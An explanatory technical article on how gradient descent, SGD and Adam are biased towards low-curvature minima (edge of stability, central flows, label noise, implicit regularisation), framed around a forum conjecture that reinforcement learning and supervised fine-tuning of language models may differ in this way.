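# Loss landscape curvature and the generalisation of solutions found by gradient descent

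## Curvature, gradient descent and the question about reinforcement learning

The loss landscape of a neural network is its training loss as a function of all its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. A large language model has billions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data, and training is a search for weights that make it low. A large network has many such settings, and researchers have long suspected that a network may do better on new data if the loss curves gently around its final weights. They have also suspected that the training method influences how gently the loss curves where training ends. In 2026, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI safety, applied this idea to reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, two ways of training a language model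 further after it has learned to write. The suggestion was that the two methods might differ because of the curvature around the weights they reach.

### Gradient descent with and without noise

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, over and over:

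w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights together, ∇L(w) for the gradient, and η for the step size, or learning rate.

Full-batch gradient descent (GD) computes the gradient over the whole training set at every step. With a million examples, that is a lot of computation for one small step, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient for a small random batch of, say, 256 examples. Averaged over all possible batches, the batch gradient equals the full gradient. The difference between the two for any single batch is the gradient noise. Its typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it.

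### Many solutions with the same training loss

A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs and is trained on one example whose inputs are both 1 and whose correct answer is 2. The squared loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, so the settings (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (10, −8) all fit perfectly.

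Gradient descent from (0, 0) nevertheless ends at (1, 1) if the steps are small enough for it to converge. The two slopes are always equal, so the weights rise together along the diagonal until they meet the line. The starting point and the update rule determine this endpoint, since the loss does not favour (1, 1) over other points on the line. A preference that comes from the training procedure rather than the stated loss is called implicit regularisation.

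Whether the preference matters depends on the data the model is used on after training. Suppose x₁ encodes the shape of a cow in a photograph, x₂ encodes grass in the background, and the right answer depends only on the shape. If every training photograph shows a cow on grass, new photographs from the same source will also have x₁ = x₂, and every solution on the line will do equally well on them. A photograph of a cow on a beach has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The solution (2, 0) still gives the right answer of 2, while (1, 1) gives 1 and (0, 2) gives 0.

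A network can generalise to new data of the same kind as its training data or to data of a different kind, and a result about one need not carry over to the other. Large networks can differ in both. For example, of two networks that fit every training example, one may have memorised noise in the data and do worse on new examples from the same source. For language models, generalisation to a different kind of data is often more interesting, such as how training on mathematics problems affects a model's coding or its conduct in conversation.

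### The Hessian

The slopes all vanish at a minimum, so the shape of the loss nearby depends on its second derivatives. The Hessian, H, is the matrix that holds them; its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. For a small displacement d away from the weights w, the loss is approximately

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + ½ dᵀHd

and at a minimum the middle term drops out.

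The last term is easiest to understand through the eigenvectors of H, which are perpendicular directions in weight space. Each has an eigenvalue λ that gives the curvature in that direction. From a minimum, moving a distance t along an eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λt². If λ is zero, the loss stays level in that direction, at least to second order.

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable in directions whose curvature exceeds 2/η. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it is proportional to the average curvature across directions. Adding independent zero-mean noise of variance σ² to every weight at a minimum raises the loss on average by about ½σ² times the trace. A landscape with one eigenvalue of 100 and ninety-nine zeros has the same trace as one with a hundred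 eigenvalues of 1, but a hundred times the sharpness. People call a minimum flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if it rises quickly, often without specifying which quantity they mean.

In the cow example the Hessian is the same at every point, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The solutions make different predictions off the grass, but curvature cannot tell them apart. For curvature to vary from one solution to the next, the model has to depend on its weights in a nonlinear way, and the smallest useful case is a loss with a product in it:

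L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

A two-layer network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, trained on one example with input 1 and target 1, has the loss ½(ab − 1)². Its minima form the curve ab = 1. The gradient is (ab − 1)·(b, a), and the Hessian has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 in both off-diagonal entries.

On the curve, 2ab − 1 equals 1, so the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0. One eigenvalue is therefore zero, and the other equals the trace, a² + b². The zero eigenvalue is for the direction (a, −b), which runs along the curve, and the eigenvalue a² + b² is for the direction (b, a), which is perpendicular to it. Since (a − b)² cannot be negative, a² + b² is at least 2ab, which is 2 on the curve. The minimum of 2 occurs at a = b = 1 and a = b = −1.

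| a | b | Sharpness, a² + b² | Approximate loss after a move of 0.1 across the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16.06 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.50 |

If training takes extremely small steps along the exact gradient, the starting point determines where on the curve it ends, because a² and b² always change by the same amount and so a² − b² stays constant. Training from (1, 0) ends at roughly (1.27, 0.79), where the sharpness is 2.24, and training from (2, 0) ends at roughly (2.06, 0.49), where it is 4.47. This idealised training has no tendency towards the flat point at (1, 1). If real training has such a tendency, it must come from departures from the ideal, and the candidates are the finite size of the steps and the noise in the gradient.

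Every point on the curve computes the same function, since the output is ab times the input and ab is 1 throughout. A method that favoured (1, 1) over (10, 0.1) would therefore cut the sharpness fiftyfold without changing any prediction. This is the reverse of the cow model, where the predictions varied and the curvature stayed the same. In a large network both vary, and experiments are needed to find out whether they vary together.

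### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Developers first train it to predict internet text, then fine-tune it on instructions, then apply reinforcement learning. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* describes this order. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses responses that people or other models have already written. Its loss is −log p(y | x), averaged over those responses, so training makes them more probable.

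In reinforcement learning the model writes the responses itself, and each one earns a reward r. The aim is a high average reward, and its gradient, the policy gradient, is the average of

r · ∇ log p(y | x)

over responses sampled from the model as it currently is ("policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses actions). Subtracting a baseline from r, such as the average reward for the prompt, makes the estimate less noisy and leaves its average unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the response. The difference between reward and baseline is the advantage.

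Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes r from an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called it the major new training stage of 2025. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Most versions also limit how far one update can shift the probabilities.

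SFT and RLVR are more similar than their names suggest. With a reward of 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one and no baseline, the policy gradient amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. RLVR differs from ordinary SFT because the responses come from the model in its current state and, when a baseline is used, wrong answers get a negative weight, which lowers their probability.

### The conjecture

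The comparison with GD and SGD comes from the discussion under a LessWrong post, *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026). The author gathered findings that RLVR and SFT change a language model in different ways, and asked readers to treat the whole as "watercooler talk". The author wrote the post pseudonymously at MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers, and LessWrong's *MATS Program* page dates it to 9 June 2026. Its main evidence is *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which locates RLVR's weight changes in an "off-principal, low-curvature region", away from the directions in which the weight matrices act most strongly.

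One commenter objected that, with enough training, RLVR can produce solutions that the original model never finds, and that studies with the opposite result may have stopped too early. In a reply, apparently by the post's author, the writer accepted that reinforcement learning is inefficient but argued that experiments can account for this. The writer cited evidence that SFT causes as little forgetting as reinforcement learning when both keep the model equally close to its starting behaviour, and interpreted low forgetting as a kind of inertia, or an "inability to pass through regions of high curvature". The writer thought the remaining differences might be only a matter of efficiency, but found it plausible that the contrast was "more like GD vs SGD in finding different types of solutions", which would generalise differently "because of the curvature bias". The writer added, "On priors this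 would surprise me for RL", but said the papers had shifted that view a bit.

This is a tentative remark in a comment thread and should not be judged as a published hypothesis, but it depends on three claims that researchers can check. The first is that GD and SGD reach different solutions. The second is that curvature causes those solutions to generalise differently, which cannot be taken for granted, as the curve ab = 1 shows. The third is that something in reinforcement learning or SFT steers training according to curvature in a comparable way.

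The author also does not specify which method corresponds to SGD, and one can argue for either. Reinforcement learning looks noisier at the level of a single response, because the reward is one number for a text of hundreds or thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model writes in), and another sample for the same prompt might have received the opposite reward. In SFT the responses are fixed, so the only noise comes from the random choice of examples. If RLVR is therefore the counterpart of SGD, it should end in flatter regions than SFT.

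But the post's wording is "RL vs SFT", and if "GD vs SGD" in the reply follows the same order, reinforcement learning corresponds to GD. Common practice gives this reading some support. Implementations of reinforcement learning for language models often average over thousands of responses per update and use step sizes of 3 × 10⁻⁶ or less, both of which reduce the effect of noise on training. SFT would then be the noisier method and should find the flatter solutions. The phrase about high curvature doesn't show which reading is right, since noise can drive training out of sharp regions and a lack of noise can leave it unable to cross them.

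Neither assignment is exact. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) observes that reinforcement learning has largely inherited its optimisation practices from pre-training and SFT, including AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. So the usual comparison is between two runs of AdamW, both on random batches. The objectives are a deeper mismatch. GD and SGD descend the same loss and differ only in how accurately they estimate its gradient, whereas SFT and RLVR optimise different functions on different text. At the same weights, the SFT loss and the average reward have different Hessians, so a claim that one method ends somewhere flatter has no definite meaning unless one specifies which function's curvature is meant.

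## How the step size limits the curvature training can settle in

Gradient descent can diverge if its step size is too large for the curvature of the loss. The one-dimensional loss ½λx² has curvature λ and slope λx, so one step of gradient descent with step size η moves x to x − ηλx, or (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ is below 1, x approaches the minimum from one side. If it is between 1 and 2, x jumps to the other side of the minimum at every step but still gets closer. If it is above 2, each jump lands further away than the last and x diverges. The largest curvature at which gradient descent is stable is therefore 2/η.

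On a quadratic loss with many weights, the displacement along each eigenvector of the Hessian follows this rule independently, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η makes the whole run diverge. Any smooth loss is nearly quadratic close to a minimum, so gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η unless it lands exactly on it.

Along the curve of minima of the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², the sharpness is a² + b². With a step size of η = 0.5, the sharpness limit 2/η is 4. At (3, 1/3) the sharpness is 9.11, and each step multiplies a small error perpendicular to the curve by 1 − 0.5 × 9.11, or −3.56. At (1.5, 2/3) the sharpness is 2.69 and the factor is −0.35. Gradient descent can therefore settle at (1.5, 2/3) but not at (3, 1/3). With η = 0.2 the limit would be 10, so it could settle at either.

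### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training usually comes near this limit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using all 5,000 at every step. With a step size of 2/600, which puts the limit at 600, the sharpness kept rising until the network classified 99% of the pictures correctly, apart from a brief dip at the start. They called this rise progressive sharpening.

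With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction, a little further each time, as they would on a quadratic. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. On a quadratic the run would have diverged, but here the loss came down again. It kept falling over longer spans, with frequent rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

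One of their experiments supports the view that the step size had stopped the sharpness from rising. They trained at a step size of 2/200 and cut it to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new limit.

The same pattern appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks trained on the 5,000 pictures, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. For one of those three, a version of VGG, Cohen and colleagues simulated training with infinitely small steps, a path known as the gradient flow, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable along that whole path, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps. The sharpness limit at that step size is 12.5, less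 than a hundredth of the highest sharpness on the gradient flow.

The most common form of momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, which raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η. The sharpness then rises to this higher limit.

None of this requires randomness. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) point out in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* that the CIFAR-10 runs were unstable without any batches, so the instability can't come from an unlucky batch, which people often blame for loss spikes. They also give a simpler example, a linear classifier trained by full-batch gradient descent (GD) to tell handwritten zeros from eights. Its loss is convex, so it has no bad local minima, yet efficient runs are still unstable. Random batches tend to lower the sharpness further, but GD is already biased against high curvature. So in the LessWrong analogy, whichever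 method corresponds to GD cannot represent training that ignores curvature.

### Why training does not diverge

The quadratic approximation treats the curvature as constant. In a network it varies from place to place, and Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed how this variation brings training back from the brink. Suppose the weights are swinging around a point w̄ and are currently a distance x away from it along u, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Write S for that eigenvalue, the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

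∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The term xSu causes the swings. It changes sign whenever x does, so it largely cancels from one step to the next. The term ½x²∇S comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest, and x² is positive on both sides of the swing, so every step also moves the weights a short way towards lower sharpness. The effect grows with the square of the swing, so it is negligible until the swings become large.

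The result is a cycle. Progressive sharpening raises S above 2/η, and the swings start to grow exponentially. They eventually become large enough for the third-order term to outweigh progressive sharpening, so S falls. Once S is below 2/η the swings shrink, and progressive sharpening takes over again. With y for the amount by which S exceeds 2/η, a simplified version of the cycle is

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

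y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. The sharpness starts to fall when the size of x exceeds √(2α/β). After a change of variables, the equations become the ones ecologists use to model predator and prey populations.

Over many cycles, gradient descent behaves approximately as if it were minimising the loss with the sharpness constrained to at most 2/η. Damian and colleagues prove this assuming that progressive sharpening is present and that only one eigenvalue has reached the limit.

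In the two-weight loss, infinitely small steps keep a² − b² constant, but a step of size η multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which is slightly less than 1 when the weights are a little way off the curve. Each such step therefore brings a² and b² closer together, which lowers the sharpness of the nearby minima. Starting from (2.1, 0.5), infinitely small steps would end at about (2.09, 0.48), where the sharpness is 4.62. With η = 0.5, for which the sharpness limit is 4, the weights overshoot the curve by growing amounts for eleven steps, until ab falls to 0.45. The overshoots then shrink, and training settles near (1.74, 0.57), where the sharpness is 3.37. Starting from (3, 0.34), however, the same step size makes the weights diverge.

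Unlike a deep network, the example has no progressive sharpening to push the sharpness back up after the swings have lowered it, so training ends well below the limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that two-layer networks and matrix factorisation often end with a similar gap, whereas deep networks tend to end just below 2/η.

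### The central flow

When several eigenvalues reach the limit together, the swings interact and often become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025, avoided this difficulty by predicting only the time-averaged path. If the swings average to zero and have variance σ², the term xSu drops out of the average gradient and the averaged weights follow

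dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

This smooth path is the central flow. Its second term acts as a penalty on sharpness, although the loss itself contains no such penalty. At the edge of stability, the variance σ² must take the one value that makes the penalty exactly cancel progressive sharpening. That value is 2α/β, the square of the threshold in the simplified cycle. When sharpness is below the limit, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as the gradient flow. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

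They tested the predictions on real networks, including a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01. Its sharpness reached the limit after about 2,900 steps, and a second eigenvalue followed at about 3,600. The weights stayed close to the central flow throughout but moved far from the gradient flow. The theory also predicted the smoothed training loss and the variance of the swings along each unstable direction, though the individual swings looked erratic. The smoothed loss is higher than the loss on the central flow itself because the actual weights bounce between the walls of a valley while the flow runs along its floor.

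This is strong evidence for the mechanism, since a theory that had the feedback wrong would be unlikely to predict the path, the variance and the loss together. But the derivation is informal, and the predictions become less accurate at large step sizes. Large loss spikes and higher-order effects can also make the predictions inaccurate, more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. SFT uses cross-entropy, so the theory is less reliable for SFT.

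In the central flow, a larger step size η both moves training faster along its path and shrinks the region that the path can enter. Two full-batch runs from the same starting weights can therefore end at different weights even if only their step sizes differ.

### Adam and preconditioned sharpness

Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, keeps a running average ν of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by √ν. Stability then depends on the curvature after this rescaling. This curvature is measured by the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian of the loss and P is the diagonal matrix of the √ν values.

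Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, measured the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, which is the curvature after Adam's rescaling of each parameter, during full-batch training. It typically rose to (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η) and stayed there, where η is the step size and β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. At the common value of β₁ = 0.9, the limit is 38/η. On one small network, they found the corresponding behaviour with eight adaptive optimisers, including AdamW.

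The raw sharpness, that of H itself, usually kept rising. When the preconditioned sharpness crosses the limit, the swings produce large gradients, which increase ν and so shorten the steps. This restores stability even if the raw sharpness has not fallen. With ν frozen, the raw sharpness mostly stopped rising at the limit. Adapting ν therefore lets Adam continue into sharper regions.

At a larger step size, the raw sharpness also dropped when Adam became unstable, much as it does with plain gradient descent. When training an image network to a training loss of 0.1, Adam found sharper solutions if the step size was smaller or ν adapted faster. Adam reached much sharper solutions than momentum gradient descent at the same training speed, though momentum with a small step size could still end somewhere sharper than Adam with a large one.

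Adaptive optimisers still have some bias towards low curvature. In the central-flow paper, Cohen and colleagues analysed a simplified optimiser that rescales all weights by one shared factor. At the edge of stability, its effective step size averages 2/S whatever the nominal step size, which only sets the strength of the penalty on sharpness. When they removed this penalty from the equations, training passed through sharper regions and was slower in the long run. They found similar behaviour in RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The raw sharpness can thus rise during training and still be lower than it would have been without the oscillations. Theory for Adam itself is newer and includes *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) and *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026).

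### When the limit has little effect

The limit changes the path of training only if training reaches it. If the step size is below 2 divided by the highest sharpness along the gradient flow, many networks follow the gradient flow to the end, and a somewhat smaller step size would lead to the same solution. In the 2021 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the sharpness rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy data, so even ordinary step sizes may be below this threshold in those cases. A short run can also end before reaching the limit, which took the vision transformer about 2,900 steps. With Adam, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes levels off below the limit at extremely small step sizes.

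These exceptions could matter for reinforcement learning on language models, because its step sizes are often small. At a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁶ with β₁ = 0.9, Adam's limit on the preconditioned sharpness is above 12 million. Training could still reach this limit, because preconditioning divides the curvature by gradient sizes that may be tiny. Researchers would have to measure the preconditioned sharpness during such a run to find out whether it does.

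Most schedules lower the step size towards the end of training, which raises the limit on curvature. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) tracked preconditioned sharpness in GPT-style transformers trained with AdamW. The sharpness fell while the step size increased, stayed at the limit while the step size was constant, and rose again as the step size decreased. A large step size early in training therefore does not guarantee low sharpness at the end.

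With cross-entropy loss, sharpness often drops late in training because the network becomes confident, so low sharpness at the end need not come from the step size. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. This curvature falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, which can lower the sharpness even if the outputs are as sensitive to the weights as before.

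## How mini-batch noise moves training towards flatter solutions

On the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², a step taken a little way off the curve of minima shrinks the imbalance a² − b² and so lowers the sharpness of the nearby minima. Noise can keep this going after training has reached the curve. Let r be the residual at a given step: the network's output ab minus the label that the step uses. The gradient of ½r² is r·(b, a), so a becomes a − ηrb and b becomes b − ηra. After squaring both and subtracting, the cross terms cancel:

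a² − b² ← (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

On the curve ab = 1 the sharpness equals √((a² − b²)² + 4), so it depends only on the imbalance.

Full-batch GD stops moving once r is zero, whatever imbalance is left. If a fresh random error with standard deviation σ is added to the label at every step, the residual on the curve equals that error, so r² averages σ² instead of falling to zero. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, each step multiplies the imbalance by about 0.9975, which halves it every 277 steps. At that rate, training that starts at (2, 0.5) goes from a sharpness of 4.25 to 2.74 in 277 steps and to 2.02 in 1,000, and the weights eventually fluctuate around the flattest point.

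Small batches can have the same effect without any artificial noise. Suppose two training examples both have input 1, but their labels are 1.5 and 0.5. The loss is lowest where ab = 1. Full-batch GD stops there because the residuals, −0.5 and 0.5, average to zero. SGD with batches of one example uses a residual of −0.5 or 0.5 at every step, so the imbalance keeps shrinking by the same factor of 0.9975. If both labels were 1, SGD would stop at the first point it reached on the curve, as GD does.

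Ordinary mini-batch noise therefore vanishes once the network fits every example exactly, which large networks can often do. With cross-entropy loss, the noise shrinks but doesn't vanish, because the predicted probability of the right answer never reaches 1.

### Label noise and the Hessian trace

Guy Blanc and colleagues proved in 2020 that label noise has a similar effect in general models with squared loss. If training starts at a solution with zero loss, and a small move to another such solution would lower the Hessian trace, the noise drives the weights away in that direction. But the proof only follows the weights over a distance too short to affect the model's predictions, as Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, point out. They extended the result to long distances. With batch size B, label-noise SGD approaches a stationary point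 of L + cR, where c = ησ²/B and

R = ¼ Σλᵢ + (η/16) Σλᵢ² + (η²/48) Σλᵢ³ + …

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For small steps only the first term matters, and R is a quarter of the trace.

The trace appears because two effects of curvature nearly cancel. Label noise perturbs the weights most in the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive, which at zero loss are the directions of high curvature. High curvature also pulls the weights back faster, so they jitter with roughly the same variance, c/2, in every curved direction. Jitter of variance v along an eigenvector pushes the weights towards a lower eigenvalue with an average force of ½v∇λᵢ, through the same third-order term that stabilises full-batch training. Summing these forces over all directions gives ¼c times the gradient of the trace. Label noise acts in every curved direction and at any step size, whereas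 the swings at the edge of stability occur only in the few directions that have reached the limit.

When the steps are large, the later terms of R penalise large eigenvalues disproportionately. In the two-weight example, the jitter of ab around 1 adds to the residual, which raises the average of r² from σ² to about 2σ²/(2 − ηS), where S is the sharpness. For η = 0.1 and S = 4.25, this makes the imbalance shrink 27% faster, which agrees with the formula for R.

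The theorem assumes a smooth model, a step size clearly below the stability limit and a starting point already close to zero loss. It also assumes a technical condition that rules out regions where the loss is above zero but extremely flat. Under these conditions, training comes near an approximate stationary point of the regularised loss, which need not be the flattest solution available. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) develops a mathematical framework for the same stage of training.

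None of this applies to plain SGD once the network has fitted the data. Damian, Ma and Lee note that mini-batch SGD stays at a zero-loss solution if it starts there, however poor that solution is.

### What finite steps add to the loss

Before the network has fitted its data, both GD and SGD have a bias that comes from taking steps of finite size. The gradient flow bends continuously as the slope changes, but a step of gradient descent goes straight. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, asked which smooth path the steps do follow. If the weights move smoothly according to dw/dt = g(w), then after a time η they have reached approximately

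w + ηg + ½η²(∇g)g

A step of gradient descent reaches w − η∇L. To make the two agree, write g = −∇L + ηg₁ and choose g₁ so that the terms in η² cancel. This requires g₁ = −½H∇L, where H is the Hessian. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, the correction equals −¼∇‖∇L‖². Gradient descent therefore approximately follows the gradient flow of a modified loss:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The error per step is of order η³, compared with η² for the flow on L alone.

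In the two-weight example, the extra term is (η/4)r²(a² + b²). Descending this term for the duration of one step multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − η²r², which agrees with the exact identity. The term is zero at every minimum, so it affects the path GD takes to the curve of minima but does not move GD along that curve.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, did the corresponding calculation for SGD. They divided the training set into m batches with losses L₁ to Lₘ and used each batch once per pass, or epoch. Each step after the first starts from weights that the earlier batches have already moved, so to second order an epoch ends at

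w − ηΣ∇Lⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼ∇Lₖ

where Hⱼ is the Hessian of Lⱼ and k runs over the batches that came before j. Every order of the batches has a reverse, in which k comes after j, so averaging over all orders gives half the sum over all pairs of different batches. That is half of m²H∇L minus the terms that pair a batch with itself, ΣHⱼ∇Lⱼ. Matching this endpoint to a smooth path of duration mη gives the modified loss

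L + (η/4m) Σ‖∇Lᵢ‖²

An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so this can also be written as

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L‖²

The first two terms are the modified loss of GD. The last term penalises differences between the batch gradients, and unlike the GD term it can be positive at a minimum. In the example with labels 1.5 and 0.5, the two gradients on the curve are −0.5·(b, a) and 0.5·(b, a), so the penalty is (η/16)(a² + b²), which is proportional to the sharpness. This penalty also equals the leading term of the label-noise penalty for σ = 0.5 and a batch size of 1. If the network fits every example, all the batch gradients are zero and so is the penalty.

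Because the variance of a batch gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to η/B when batches are small. A fixed batch order can also produce the bias, as long as gradients differ between batches. If a second epoch uses the batches of the first in reverse order, the order-dependent part of the correction cancels, and a single run follows the modified loss without any averaging.

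The analysis assumes that mη is small, which is a weakness. With 50,000 examples in batches of 50, m is 1,000, and at practical step sizes the neglected terms may be as important as the ones Smith and colleagues kept. They also trained networks at a small step size with the penalty added explicitly to the loss, and this closed the gap in test accuracy between small and large steps. The experiment shows that the penalty can produce the benefit of large steps, but not that ordinary SGD gets its benefit that way.

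### Stability when every example is fitted

SGD can be unstable at a minimum even if the network fits every example there. The gradient noise is zero at the minimum itself but not a short distance away. Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E analysed this kind of stability in 2018, and a model with one weight is enough to show the effect. Suppose example i has the loss ½hᵢw², so that w = 0 fits them all. A batch whose average curvature is h_B multiplies w by 1 − ηh_B. If the curvatures have mean h and variance s², and each batch consists of b independently drawn examples, then w² is multiplied on average by

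(1 − ηh)² + η²s²/b

This is below 1 if

h + s²/(bh) < 2/η

When the batch is very large, the second term disappears, leaving the usual condition for GD. With small batches, the curvature must be low on average and similar across examples.

For instance, suppose half the examples have curvature 0 and the other half have curvature 20. The full-batch curvature is 10, so GD is stable for step sizes below 0.2. At η = 0.15 it halves the distance to the minimum at every step. At the same step size, SGD with batches of one either leaves w unchanged or multiplies it by −2, so it soon moves away from the minimum. It is stable only for step sizes below 0.1. If all the examples had curvature 10, SGD would be stable up to 0.2, although the full-batch loss would be the same.

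With many weights, the condition is more complicated. Cohen and colleagues describe the 2018 criterion as sufficient but not necessary for this kind of stability.

SGD leaves an unstable minimum as soon as anything displaces the weights slightly, but at a stable minimum that fits all the data, nothing pushes it towards a flatter one. Label noise, by contrast, keeps the weights drifting even where training is stable.

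### The edge of stochastic stability

Full-batch training tends to run at its stability limit, and Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that SGD does too, but with a different measure of curvature. Their measure, batch sharpness, uses the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient. It is the average over batches of ∇L_Bᵀ H_B ∇L_B, divided by the average of ‖∇L_B‖². In the one-weight example above, with batches of one, batch sharpness is the average of h³ divided by the average of h², which is 20. This is twice the full-batch sharpness, and it equals 2/η when the step size is 0.1, the value at which SGD becomes unstable.

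In fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared error on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there at every batch size tested. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at about the same time but at a lower value, which decreased with batch size. Above a certain batch size, full-batch sharpness came close to the full-batch limit.

Changing the settings partway through training gave stronger evidence that the 2/η limit applies to batch sharpness rather than full-batch sharpness. When Andreyev and Beneventano raised the step size or reduced the batch size after batch sharpness had reached its limit, the loss spiked and the full-batch sharpness fell. The full-batch sharpness had been below both the old and the new value of 2/η, so the full-batch rule predicts neither effect. The same changes earlier in training caused no spike. SGD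 jitters throughout training because its batches differ, but the jitter limits curvature only once batch sharpness reaches 2/η.

Andreyev and Beneventano also tested whether any kind of gradient noise lowers the sharpness. Adding Gaussian noise to the full gradient, either with equal variance for every weight or with a separate variance for each, left the full-batch sharpness at 2/η. Randomly reweighting the examples, which changes the curvature from step to step as mini-batches do, kept the sharpness well below 2/η. These results suggest that a noisy gradient is not enough to lower the sharpness and that the curvature itself has to vary between steps. The experiments covered only image classification, mostly with constant step sizes and without momentum or Adam, and the researchers list language and reinforcement learning as untested.

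Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, offered an explanation of why the full-batch sharpness settles below 2/η. They added noise to the simplified cycle of full-batch training, in which x is the displacement along the most curved direction and y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

Here ζ is the gradient noise along that direction, with variance σᵤ². The equation for y is unchanged, so for the sharpness to stay level on average, x² must still average 2α/β, where α is the strength of progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. At the edge of stability in full-batch training, the instability alone keeps the swings that large. With noise, every step adds η²σᵤ² to the average of x², so the swings would grow too large unless 1 + ηy were below 1. The balance is at

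y ≈ −ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

Since σᵤ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, the gap between the sharpness and 2/η should be too, if α and β stay the same.

They trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a step size of 0.01, for which the limit is 200:

| Network | Sharpness with full batches | Sharpness with batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 207.8 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | 202 | 131 |

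In the fully connected network, the gap shrank in proportion to the batch size raised to the power −1.27, whereas the theory gives −1. The absolute size of the gap is harder to check because it depends heavily on how one measures α, so Liao and colleagues mainly compared how the gap changed with batch size.

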